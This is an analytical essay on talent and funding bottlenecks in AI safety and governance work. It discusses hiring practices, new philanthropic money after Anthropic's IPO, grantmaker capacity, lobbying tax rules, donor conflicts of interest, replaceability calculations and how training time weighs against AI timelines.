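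Prior research experience is the most important qualification for a junior researcher, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*. Several experts warn in the same guide that much AI governance research may prove useless, so employers could fill every research post without reducing the risk much. The guide's best counterexample is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank whose researchers began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers cared, and were ready to testify to Congress when interest grew. But CSET had chosen a specific tool the government could use, and many junior researchers start with a much vaguer question.

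A lack of supervisors limits this part of the field more than a lack of enthusiasm does. The MATS programme accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. Plenty of people are apparently willing to supervise, so the shortage may be of mentors whom MATS considers good enough. MATS may also have had too few places for all the good applicants. These mentors are mostly technical, and nobody has published similar figures for governance.

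Junior technical work may also become scarcer. The organisations in the MATS interviews expected that, within two to five years, AI would reduce demand for people who mainly carry out other people's technical plans.

People who combine technical and policy skills are most valuable where a question is hard to define. One of Clarke's examples was how well developers will be able to train an AI system across many separate sites. An engineer can't answer this usefully without knowing which policies depend on it. For instance, if developers no longer need one large data centre, inspectors will have trouble finding a banned training run. Someone who knows both fields can turn a general worry into a question that specialists can study.

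Engineers who could design treaty inspections are scarce because few of them apply, so telling more of them about the work may help more than another policy course would.

Only 44 of the 3,654 job postings in Żurek's data listed legal skills, and Żurek concludes that the field probably doesn't need to attract more people from law. But the job board tags only the most important skills for each post, and it is a poor guide to jobs in a regulator's legal department, such as those the European AI Office plans to fill in 2027. Roles can also be hard to fill even when there are few of them. Of the 44 postings, 27 also asked for policy skills, and 19 asked for both policy and research skills. A lawyer who can investigate a company or draft a bill therefore has better prospects than one who wants purely legal work.

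Roles that require EU citizenship are a clearer case because the law creates the shortage. The AI Office's contract jobs are open only to EU citizens, and *Talos Fellowship* explains that Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because they can take key jobs in EU institutions. Around 450 million people meet the citizenship requirement, so the scarce qualification is knowledge of AI. An experienced official in Warsaw or Madrid could learn enough about AI to be useful much faster than an American AI expert could become an EU citizen.

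The survey of 38 leaders is better evidence of demand for China specialists who speak Mandarin than of demand for specialists who know Chinese institutions well enough for negotiations.

Non-profits need communicators more than other employers do. Outreach skills appeared in 21% of their postings, compared with 6.9% of all postings on the job board. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, a training programme for people whose main work isn't research, lists communications staff and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* explains why good communicators are hard to find. They need to know whether a statement will help or silence would be better, and what a journalist needs to persuade an editor. Journalists and officials also have to trust them already. Campaigners and press officers in other fields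 have often spent years building these skills and contacts, which raises the question of why employers don't hire more of them.

### Do employers create the shortage themselves?

Critics say that employers hire people they already know and then complain that nobody else is good enough. The MATS interviews partly support this criticism. Managers gave more weight to a trusted colleague's recommendation than to credentials, interviews or publications. A civil servant with excellent references is therefore at a disadvantage when applying to a think tank where nobody knows the referees.

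Suppose 40 people could run a think tank's government relations, and its staff know six of them. If the managers consider only those six and none wants to change jobs, they will report a shortage even though 34 other people could do the work.

People who have tried to enter the field describe similar problems. One had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in American government, and heard from several people in AI safety that former officials are too rigid and rule-bound. This view is strange, since employers in the field name government experience as the main thing they lack in governance. Another experienced professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Frustrated applicants are more likely to tell such stories, and some may have been unsuited to the jobs, so the stories don't show how common the problem is.

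Employers have reasons to be cautious. In an organisation with eight staff, one bad hire is a large part of the team, and a senior person may have to stop other work to correct the new hire's mistakes. Someone who has worked with a candidate for months also knows things that an interviewer won't learn. The managers MATS interviewed complained that professors describe every student as brilliant, so they learn little from academic references.

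Hiring through contacts can also bring in more candidates. *Building a high talent density organization* makes this case at SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices. It argues that the best people for a job probably won't answer an advertisement, so an employer should ask its staff whom they know and approach those people directly. This adds good candidates if the employer still advertises openly and judges everyone on the same work test, but it excludes good candidates if it replaces the advertisement.

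Some employers welcome people from other fields. BlueDot's hiring managers were willing to accept a strong record in another field from people who had thought seriously about AI risk. Yvette Bourcicot had more than two decades of experience in national security and technology policy, including a senior civilian post in the US Army's leadership, before she joined the fellowship at IAPS. But that fellowship is a three-month training programme, and many professionals with families couldn't give up a permanent job for one.

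Employers with no connection to the AI safety community have trouble finding experienced people too. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* found that 35% of British organisations surveyed had difficulty filling AI jobs, and that senior posts were particularly hard to fill. The most common barriers included candidates' lack of work experience (31%) and insufficient technical skills (30%). These weren't policy jobs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that hiring through friends doesn't fully explain why policy roles are hard to fill.

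The critics' argument is most convincing for communicators and political operators, because their skills transfer well from other fields and an employer could teach them what they need to know about AI. It explains much less about why posts that require EU citizenship, a security clearance or fluent Mandarin are hard to fill. A think tank that changes how it screens CVs still can't waive the European Commission's rules.

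Employers could find out how many good people they are missing. Some organisations that MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship does. Employers could reserve some places for candidates nobody on staff knows, mark written work anonymously, and compare how the people they hire perform a year later. A team of eight hires too few people to learn much alone, so several employers would have to pool their results.

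## Managers, grantmakers and the arrival of new money

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety work in 2017. In 2025 one foundation, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million, and it plans to give over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The new fortunes at Anthropic and OpenAI could add several times as much. Organisations can't hire and train people as fast as funding is growing, so many of them are starting to lack people, especially managers and grantmakers, more than money. Lobbying groups are an exception, because American tax law makes them harder to fund.

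### How extra money creates a shortage of people

Coefficient plans to give about two and a half times as much in 2026 as it gave in 2025. If the number of people in the field grew by 30% over the same year, the rate McAleese fitted for non-technical staff, Coefficient would have nearly twice as much money per person. Organisations can spend some of that on better pay or computing, but they have to grow to use the rest, which takes people to run hiring rounds, supervise new staff and keep the accounts. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, calls this the absorption problem.

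80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review from August 2026, reports that experts in the field see senior management and operations jobs as a significant bottleneck. 80,000 Hours knows of one AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. If each new manager could supervise six people, about six of the 40 new staff would have to be managers. With only three, the nonprofit could add about 20 people in total, however much money donors offered. Hiring all 40 would also take 3,200 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person, if each hire took 80 hours of tests, interviews and reference calls.

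### What donors have given and what they have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would have made the same pledge worth about $21 billion. The pledge's value therefore rose more than fivefold in ten months, and it could also fall quickly.

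World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that the company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed dates or recipients. The founders may use donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later. American law sets no deadline for those grants, so a founder could fulfill the whole pledge before any working charity receives money.

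| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025 | Over $400 million | Given |
| Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2026 | Over $1 billion | Planned |
| Anthropic founders' shares | $112 billion at the offer price | Pledged, but revocable |
| Anthropic employees' shares | Probably billions | Many can't sell or give away most of them until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, or $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation | Planned, with few details of how it will work |
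| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | About 26% of the company, or $220 billion at an $850 billion valuation | The foundation owns the shares and can spend on any cause that fits its mission |

Only the first row lists money that organisations have received, and most of the rest will probably go to other causes, such as global health.

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that this money could provide about $37 billion a year. According to the technology news site TNW, the estimate assumes a 10% annual payout from the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees, which Ransohoff put at roughly $370 billion. The head of Coefficient has since mentioned $40 billion, but TNW points out that this is essentially Ransohoff's figure rather than a second estimate.

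The payout rate is the weakest part of the calculation. One contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At those rates, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. If a tenth of the giving went to AI safety, the field would gain $3.7 billion a year on Ransohoff's assumption, but only $370 million to $560 million at the historical rates, about half of what Coefficient already plans to give in 2026. An organisation planning for the new money should be able to keep operating if only the lower amount arrives.

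When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud in 2022, charities in the field lost grants that its founder's fund had promised. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that gifts from Anthropic employees are different because the company has a real product and revenue, and nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares. A fall in the share price could still leave a nonprofit unable to pay people it had hired in expectation of a gift.

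The delay until spring gives organisations some time to prepare. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens, argued in December 2025 that donors who expect a large increase in funding should give before it arrives. If a charity expects $1.1 million this year and $10 million next year, another $100,000 raises its budget by 9% now or 1% later. The same reasoning applies to a manager, who can do more good by joining before 20 new colleagues than after them.

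### What managers do

Suppose a think tank wants to train 20 engineers to inspect data centres for a future treaty. A programme manager decides what the engineers should be able to do by the end, finds mentors and works out how to measure success. A recruiting lead looks for engineers who have never considered this work and designs a test to find those who would be good at it. The director's chief of staff negotiates with the funder so the director can keep meeting officials. The chief operating officer decides whether the think tank can take on the programme, then sets up the hiring, pay and management it needs.

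The jobs vary with the size of the organisation. In a small one, the chief operating officer may personally run a hiring round or an event, while outside accountants handle payroll and tax. Some chiefs of staff sit in on most of a leader's meetings and manage the leader's inbox, while others take over whole projects. One who spoke to 80,000 Hours had led a hiring round and drafted public communications, and thought the main benefit of the role was that it let the chief executive concentrate on strategy.

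These jobs attract fewer people than research does. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates are interested. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests a reason. In most companies, people compete to become the boss for the money and status, but the leader of an AI safety organisation may get no more of either than a technical researcher. So some researchers take over management because nobody else will.

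80,000 Hours cites two surveys, one of them its own, in which organisations said that senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. Lucia De Santis reports that the 80,000 Hours headhunting team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter. But those searches covered other kinds of job too, and employers can easily ask for a list of names without being ready to hire. The team has helped place more than 40 people since 2025, so most searches evidently haven't led to a hire through the team.

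### How much does a manager need to know about AI safety?

Many experienced managers who apply for these jobs are rejected early, often because they haven't shown that they understand AI safety. Employers look for this understanding because managers have to make decisions that depend on it. A chief operating officer may have to write a three-year budget while colleagues disagree about whether AI will transform the economy within two years, or decide how much public criticism the organisation should risk. The results of such decisions are slow to appear, so a manager's poor judgement may do damage before the organisation notices it.

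Employers want proof that a candidate makes good strategic decisions about AI safety, but it is hard to make such decisions outside the field. 80,000 Hours calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Managers have no equivalent of a research paper to show, so employers rely on referrals, as they do for other roles, and on people they meet at conferences, which experienced professionals have less time to attend. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy.

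Several senior staff at AI safety organisations said in 2026 that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to acquire. They were responding to two people who were trying to move into this kind of work, and who collected seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from staff in governance and in recruiting or training people for the field. One organisation had hired a senior person with no background in AI safety to deal with other institutions, and that person learned enough within weeks and has made the organisation much more efficient. But the staff disagreed about research managers, and one leader said that hiring for operations wasn't among the organisation's main problems, because a referral had filled its last vacancy.

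The interviewers had personal reasons to find that employers were overlooking people like them, and eight responses can't show how common the problem is. But the interviewers did find examples of the harm it does. At one organisation, researchers without operations experience were running operations, and colleagues had to correct their work. Another organisation was six years old and had no record of how it had made past decisions, so a newcomer had to track down former staff and ask them. An experienced administrator could prevent both problems without knowing much about AI.

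An employer that leaves a post empty for six months while it looks for someone who already knows the subject is making a serious mistake if an outsider could learn it in two, but is right to wait if the outsider would never learn to tell an important project from a fashionable one. A small organisation can reduce the risk by dividing the job. Finance, legal work and computer systems need little knowledge of AI safety, so it can hire for them from any field. Setting strategy and choosing researchers need much more, and an insider could keep those tasks while the new manager learns. The interviewee with the most direct experience of hiring looked for people who had worked at other nonprofits, a large pool, because they already understood grants and compliance rules.

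### How many grantmakers does the field need?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the estimate in March 2026, so it is rough.

Grantmakers read proposals, check applicants' records with people who have worked with them, and recommend which projects to support. They also look for projects that nobody has proposed. According to 80,000 Hours, the think tank IAPS had considered starting a policy fellowship, but launched it only after Hazell suggested it and offered a grant. In another case, Coefficient gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to found an organisation. Both had other job offers, and the grantmaker thinks they would probably have taken them if the decision had been slower.

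If 45 grantmakers, the middle of Hazell's range, give out $300 million a year, each is responsible for about $6.7 million. At that load, giving out $3 billion a year would take 450 grantmakers. The $300 million figure is probably too low, since Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million in 2025. With $400 million, the number needed falls to about 340.

Each grantmaker can handle more money as grants get larger, because checking a $10 million proposal doesn't take ten times as long as checking one for $1 million. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and gave over $140 million that year.

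| Grants per grantmaker each year | Grantmakers needed for $3 billion |
|---|---|
| $6.7 million | 450 |
| $30 million | 100 |
| $47 million (Coefficient's technical team in 2025) | 64 |
| $100 million | 30 |

In the last row, the people already doing the work could handle ten times as much money only by making very large grants, which few organisations can use well until they have more managers. New organisations also tend to start small. Coefficient's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project run by students. A foundation that looked only at large proposals would have missed it. Finding a gap, designing an organisation to fill it and persuading someone to lead it takes far more time per dollar than renewing a grant.

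Sceptics ask why Coefficient needs more staff when several well-known groups could each use another $10 million today. Muehlhauser replies that some of these groups want to rely less on Coefficient, some would spend the money on work that falls below its standard, and others are waiting for someone to review them. Even if Coefficient made five such grants, they would total $50 million, less than 2% of the expected $3 billion.

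Coefficient's behaviour also suggests that it really is short of staff. It closed an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff to find new projects, and extended a job application deadline because too few people had applied. It may still be setting its hiring bar too high. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* records a complaint that governance grantmakers have little experience of advocacy. One grantmaker replied that even advocates rarely learn which of their actions worked. That may be true, but someone who has worked in Congress can still tell whether an applicant's plan for meeting legislators is realistic.

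The evidence for a shortage comes mostly from people with a stake in the matter. 80,000 Hours says its main funder is Coefficient, and several of the people describing the shortage are grantmakers who are trying to hire. Foundations can also grow quickly when they want to. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. If the whole group of 45 grew at that rate, it would pass 100 after one year and 250 after two. The field probably needs dozens more grantmakers rather than hundreds, most urgently in the next two years.

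The field's dependence on Coefficient is another reason to want grantmakers elsewhere. Coefficient probably supplies well over half of all charitable money for AI safety, so a project that it can't or won't fund may find no other funder. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's money, had stopped funding many think tanks on the American right, and that many groups outside the United States were wary of depending on an American funder. New AI laws will need Republican votes in Congress, so a grantmaker with another source of money and good conservative contacts could be especially useful.

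### Why lobbying groups may stay short of money

American donors can deduct a gift to a charity (a 501(c)(3) organisation) from their taxable income, but not a gift to an organisation whose main work is lobbying (a 501(c)(4)). For donors in the top tax bracket, the deduction is now worth 35 cents per dollar, so a $100,000 gift costs the donor $65,000 if it goes to a charity and the full $100,000 if it goes to a lobbying group. For the same personal cost, the donor can give a charity 54% more, so a lobbying group has to do 54% more good per dollar to be the better choice.

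Charities can do some lobbying themselves. Under the spending test that many of them use, the limit rises with the charity's budget but never exceeds $1 million a year, so a research institute whose budget grows from $20 million to $100 million can't spend any more on lobbying. Private foundations such as Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund won't pay for political donations or lobbying, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*. Anthropic employees have already pledged a lot of their shares to charities. Research could therefore receive billions while lobbying gets very little, which would widen the gap Green-Lowe counted between researchers and advocates.

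Some of the new money does reach politics. By March 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, and its employees had given about $400,000 to campaigns for four candidates, according to Transformer. But election spending starts and stops with campaigns, while a lobbyist who visits the same congressional offices for years needs a steady salary. If a lobbyist costs $200,000 a year including support, a donor with $1 million could pay for five for a year, increasing the number of advocates in Green-Lowe's count by 9%. That sum is 0.1% of what Coefficient plans to give in 2026. People who can give without a tax deduction therefore have an unusual opportunity to fund lobbyists, if they can find a well-run group.

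### When an AI company's wealth pays for oversight of AI

Anthropic's founders and employees may soon be among the largest donors to organisations that evaluate Anthropic, propose rules for it or report on it. Even if the donors ask for nothing, the director of an evaluation group may soften a report because next year's salaries depend on people who would dislike it. World Journal reports that the founders will keep 50.1% of Anthropic's votes even after giving away most of their shares, so they will still control the company that these groups examine.

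Money can also change which ideas get support. Transformer expects donations to favour evaluations, technical research and governance proposals that a company could accept, with little going to groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to stop the development of the most powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. She has an interest in the matter too, and a funder could have other reasons to refuse. But if most donors share the outlook of one company's staff, campaigns for a halt could go underfunded without anyone intending it.

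METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it is stricter than this in practice and has turned down gifts to protect its impartiality. If Anthropic's staff paid METR's salaries, fewer people would believe METR's finding that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses gifts from ordinary employees of frontier AI companies. Epoch AI accepts money from the companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

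Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the February 2026 version, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. If such donations count as a financial interest, the company could have fewer reviewers to choose from.

An organisation that accepts such gifts can reduce the problem by selling donated shares immediately. An evaluator that holds $10 million in Anthropic stock would lose $2 million if a critical report lowered the price by 20%. The organisation can also limit how much of its budget comes from one company's staff, and ask for several years' money in advance so that no single report puts the next payment at risk. Donors can also give to a pooled fund and let independent grantmakers choose the recipients. But if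 they all use Coefficient's funds, even more decisions will depend on one organisation. Coefficient itself has asked for other funders who could "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

Refusing Anthropic's money matters most for evaluators, auditors and journalists, whose work is of little use if people don't trust it. It matters less for a programme that trains civil servants or a laboratory that builds inspection devices, because others can check the results. Donors with no ties to an AI company can therefore do the most good by supporting the groups that have to refuse Anthropic's money.

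## Estimating what one person would add

A shortage in the field doesn't mean that a particular person should fill it, because an equally good runner-up may be available. To estimate their own contribution, people have to compare what would happen if they took the job with what would happen if they didn't:

gain = own output − replacement's output + what the displaced candidate does elsewhere − what the person gives up

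Output here means good done per year. The replacement's output is the good that would be done in the post without this person, so it is zero if the employer would leave the post empty. The displaced candidate is the runner-up, who now does something else. What the person gives up is the good that would go undone if they left their present job, which is usually less than all the good they do there because their old employer can find a replacement too.

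In an invented example, an applicant would produce 10 units of good a year in a new job, and the runner-up would produce 7. If the applicant takes the job, the runner-up will do 3 units of good elsewhere, and the applicant will give up the 2 they would otherwise have done. The gain is 10 − 7 + 3 − 2 = 4 units, less than half of what the applicant would appear to achieve.

An applicant may not get the job, so the value of applying also depends on the fallback:

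value of applying = chance of an offer × value if hired + chance of no offer × value of the fallback

The value if hired is the sum of the first three terms of the gain, which is 6 in the example. With a 25% chance of an offer and the present job (worth 2) as the fallback, applying is worth 3, or 1 more than staying. If the applicant had to resign before applying and the fallback were worth only 0.5, applying would be worth slightly less than staying.

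### Would someone else have done the work?

The replacement's output is the most disputed term. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone who saved nine, so by taking it she saves only one more life a week. If she took a well-paid job instead and gave away two thirds of her salary, she would be much harder to replace, because the next person in that job would probably keep the money.

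MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working at a charity. He assumed that the donations would pay for two workers at a charity ten times as effective, and that half the good from the graduate's own charity job would have happened anyway. In Sophie's case, though, that share was nine tenths. Nobody had measured it, and lowering it from nine tenths to a half makes a charity worker's contribution five times as large.

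Comparing a worker only with their immediate replacement also leaves out what the replacement does instead, and whom that displaces in turn. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the "Iteration Effect". Suppose Ann takes a job and produces 10 units, where the runner-up, Ben, would have produced 9. Ben takes another job and produces 6, displacing Cara, who would have produced 5 there. Cara then fills a post that would have stayed empty and produces 3. The total gain is 10 − 9 + 6 − 5 + 3 = 5, whereas comparing Ann only with Ben gives 1.

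80,000 Hours used the simple version in its early days and later retracted it. In its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd gave three reasons why people had given the argument too much weight: the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the person who gets the offer may be much better than the runner-up, and the runner-up is free to do something useful elsewhere. Todd apologised for a misleadingly simple account that may have put people off jobs at good organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He also rejected using the argument to excuse harmful work, since someone who causes only half of a large harm still causes a lot of harm.

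The number of extra jobs that one more applicant creates depends on how employers hire. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) explains that in an ordinary labour market, one more willing worker pushes wages down very slightly. Employers then hire a little more and some other workers leave, so total employment rises by somewhere between zero and one. The essay gives rough estimates for different kinds of employer:

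| How employers hire | Extra jobs per entrant | Possible example in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of places | Close to 0 | A government office with a headcount limit |
| Charities whose applicants strongly prefer charity work | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | A think tank with many committed applicants |
| Anyone good enough gets a job | Close to 1 | A well-funded group looking for rare skills |

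The essay covers only the number of jobs, not how well people do them. Someone who takes one of a fixed number of posts at a regulator can still do a lot of good if they can run an investigation and the runner-up couldn't have.

The gap in ability between the first and second choice depends on how widely ability varies. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes a simulation of this by Robert Wiblin. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times better than the rest, the gap grows with the number of applicants. In that case, the best of 400 applicants could be especially hard to replace. Wiblin was unsure which distribution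 fits real jobs, and noted some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine.

The result changes when an employer hires several people at once. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If someone dropped out of a fellowship with 45 places, the 46th-ranked applicant would take the free place. The fellowship would lose almost nothing if the 45th-ranked fellow dropped out, but it could lose a lot if the best one did. Applicants rarely know where they rank, so most of them should assume they are closer to the cut-off than to the top.

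Employers report large gaps between candidates, but the evidence is limited. In a survey of seven people running effective altruism organisations, the median reported gap between their first and second choices was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. One reader calculated that this was about a third of the value of the post and thought it far too high. Employers have seen how their first choice does the job, but can only guess how the runner-up would have done. Different test questions might also have produced a different first choice. When Wiblin added errors of judgement to the simulation, the gaps shrank.

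By 2020 Todd was recommending that people spend less time on the question. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, discuss a "replaceability factor", a person's true impact divided by their apparent impact. Todd guessed that supply and demand reduce impact by about half on average. Organisations can differ in effectiveness by far more than a factor of two, so he thought it more useful to ask how good the organisation is and how well the person fits the job. One half is a reasonable default unless the applicant learns something specific, such as that the post has been empty for a year.

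Todd also pointed out that two of the terms tend to offset each other. The person who takes a job frees a strong candidate for other work if the runner-up is just as good, and gets full credit for the output if nobody else could do it. Koehler objected that a freed candidate achieves little if there are no good jobs left. This is a problem for junior governance researchers, because the field probably produces more fellows each year than it has jobs for. An experienced regulator who loses out on one job is much more likely to find another where they can help.

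The displaced candidate may also have different priorities. *Replaceability with differing priorities* explains that someone who takes a post from an equally good candidate may mostly be advancing that candidate's priorities. Suppose someone worried about AI-enabled coups gets a think-tank job, and the runner-up goes to work on pandemics instead. The person hired should count the pandemic work at the value they place on it, which may be much less than the runner-up would.

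### Comparative advantage

People who can see each other's options can sometimes do more good by dividing the work between them. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example with two people and two kinds of job:

| | Output in research | Output in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If there is room for both Carlie and Dave in outreach, both should do it, for a total of 11 units. If there is only one post of each kind, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8. Swapping them gives 6. Dave is worse at research than Carlie, and worse at research than at outreach, but he has a comparative advantage in research because he would give up only 3 units by doing it instead of outreach, while Carlie would give up 5.

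This works only if people respond to each other. If Dave will take the outreach post regardless of what Carlie does, she should do research and produce 2, since a second person in outreach would add nothing. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* argues that the theory misleads people more often than it helps, because they think about their own skills and forget to ask what work is in demand. Two friends who are the only candidates for the same two jobs should consider comparative advantage, but that situation is rare.

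People also compare themselves with the wrong group. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* points out that someone whose friends are all brilliant at starting organisations may wrongly conclude that they should do something else, even though hardly anyone outside that circle can start one. A former congressional aide surrounded by other former aides could make the same mistake about lobbying.

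80,000 Hours suggests starting with the job in which a person would do most good if nobody else reacted, and adjusting only if there is good evidence about other people's options. Hiring managers have some of that evidence, so an applicant can ask them how much the other candidates would achieve in the post and what those candidates would do if they didn't get it. They can also ask how large an annual donation the organisation would accept in place of their work. The answers will be rough and perhaps flattering, but if a manager would prefer $30,000 a year, the applicant learns that the manager values their work at less than that.

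### Making other people more productive

Managers, recruiters, trainers and grantmakers do most of their good through other people, so people sometimes call these multiplier roles. Suppose ten researchers each produce 30 units a year, and a good chief of staff raises their output by 15%. The chief of staff adds 45 units, more than any one of the researchers. But the extra output does no good if the research is useless, so people in these roles should be even more careful than researchers about whom they work for.

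Some multiplier roles also take years to produce results. A chief of staff can save a director time in the first month, whereas a recruiter may persuade a student who won't be useful until 2029. Todd spent years building the effective altruism community instead of working directly on AI, partly because new members could switch to whatever problem turned out to be most pressing. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the case for direct work had become stronger as he came to expect advanced AI sooner. By the same reasoning, managing people who are already working now looks better than it did, compared with recruiting people who need long training.

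### How long the work will matter

Even free training can reduce what a person adds, because the most important decisions may come before it ends. To estimate this loss, suppose the period in which a person's work can make a difference has the same chance of ending each year. If the median length of that period is m years, the chance that it is still open after t years is 2^(−t/m). At the same yearly output, a person who starts work after t years can expect to add that share of what they would add by starting now. To make up for the delay, they have to multiply their output by 2^(t/m).

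The table shows what two years of full-time training cost under this model:

| Median time left | Expected years of useful work if they start now | If they start in two years | Value lost | Rise in output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.3 | 2.7 | 37% | 59% |
| 7 years | 10.1 | 8.3 | 18% | 22% |
| 15 years | 21.6 | 19.7 | 9% | 10% |

A median of seven years would fit the Summit guests' median date of 2033 for AGI, if the work stopped mattering when AGI arrived. With that median, another year of training is worthwhile if it raises later output by more than 10%. With a median of three years, it has to raise output by more than 26%. A master's degree could easily make a new graduate 22% more productive, but is much less likely to do that for someone who has already written regulations for ten years.

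Training on the job loses less output. If a trainee is half as productive as usual for the two years, the loss with a seven-year median falls from 18% to 9%, and later output has to rise by only 11% to make up for it.

The model overstates the case for training in some ways. It assumes a constant chance that the period ends, so in some cases the period lasts much longer than expected, which favors training. If the period were certain to end after exactly three years, someone who trained for two would have one year left and would need to triple their output to make up for the lost time. The model also ignores the field's growth. If the field grows 30% a year and returns are logarithmic, two years of training must slightly more than double a person's output to be worthwhile, even if the median length of the period is seven years.

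It is too harsh in other ways. AGI might not end the period, since governments would still have to decide who may use it and for what. Policy windows also open unpredictably, so a person who is ready for one may do more than someone who worked through five quiet years. *The US AI policy landscape* gives the example of biosecurity specialists who suddenly became trusted advisers when COVID-19 arrived.

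Todd's advice in the 2026 interview is to plan for several futures at once. He describes three:

- AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030. Todd mentions that Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%.
- The same thing happens in the early 2030s, because of bottlenecks such as a slowdown in the supply of computing power.
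- Scaling up AI becomes too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

Todd concludes that most people should plan for a date slightly later than the earliest one. Some people argue for acting as if the earliest date were right, because the world would be least prepared and each person's help would count for most. But someone who has just started college could do very little by 2029, and Todd thinks an official with ten years' experience might have 10 or even 100 times as much influence as a new graduate. He therefore suggests that younger people lean towards the middle scenario, while people who are already established can concentrate on the early one.

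The timing model gives some support to this advice. If a graduate spends ten years rising through government and achieves nothing on the way, a seven-year median means they need to end up 2.7 times as influential to make the wait worthwhile. Todd's lower figure of 10 would leave plenty of room for the risk of never reaching a senior post. With a three-year median, they need to end up ten times as influential. Todd's lower figure would then be enough only if they were certain to succeed, which makes the ten-year plan a poor choice for most people.

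*The US AI policy landscape* generally advises people early in their careers to build contacts and general policy skills before specialising in AI. But it advises anyone who expects the key decisions within three to five years to look sooner for jobs that involve AI, such as congressional staff posts, which often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to quick promotion.

### Which work will stay human?

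AI systems may take over part of a job long before they can do all of it, and this can make the remaining human part more valuable. Suppose a policy project takes ten days, six for reading and drafting and four for meeting officials and negotiating the wording. If AI cuts the reading and drafting to half a day, the project takes four and a half days, and one person can finish more than twice as many projects. Meetings and negotiation then take up almost 90% of the time, so being good at them matters much more.

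Todd gives a similar account of radiologists. AI is good at reading scans, but that is only about a third of a radiologist's work, and employment in the profession has gone up. He suggests that skills are most likely to gain value if they are hard to automate completely, useful alongside AI, and hard for other people to learn, and if society could use far more of them. Negotiating a bill meets the first three criteria quite well but may not meet the last, because a legislature can pass only a few AI laws a year, however many negotiators are available.

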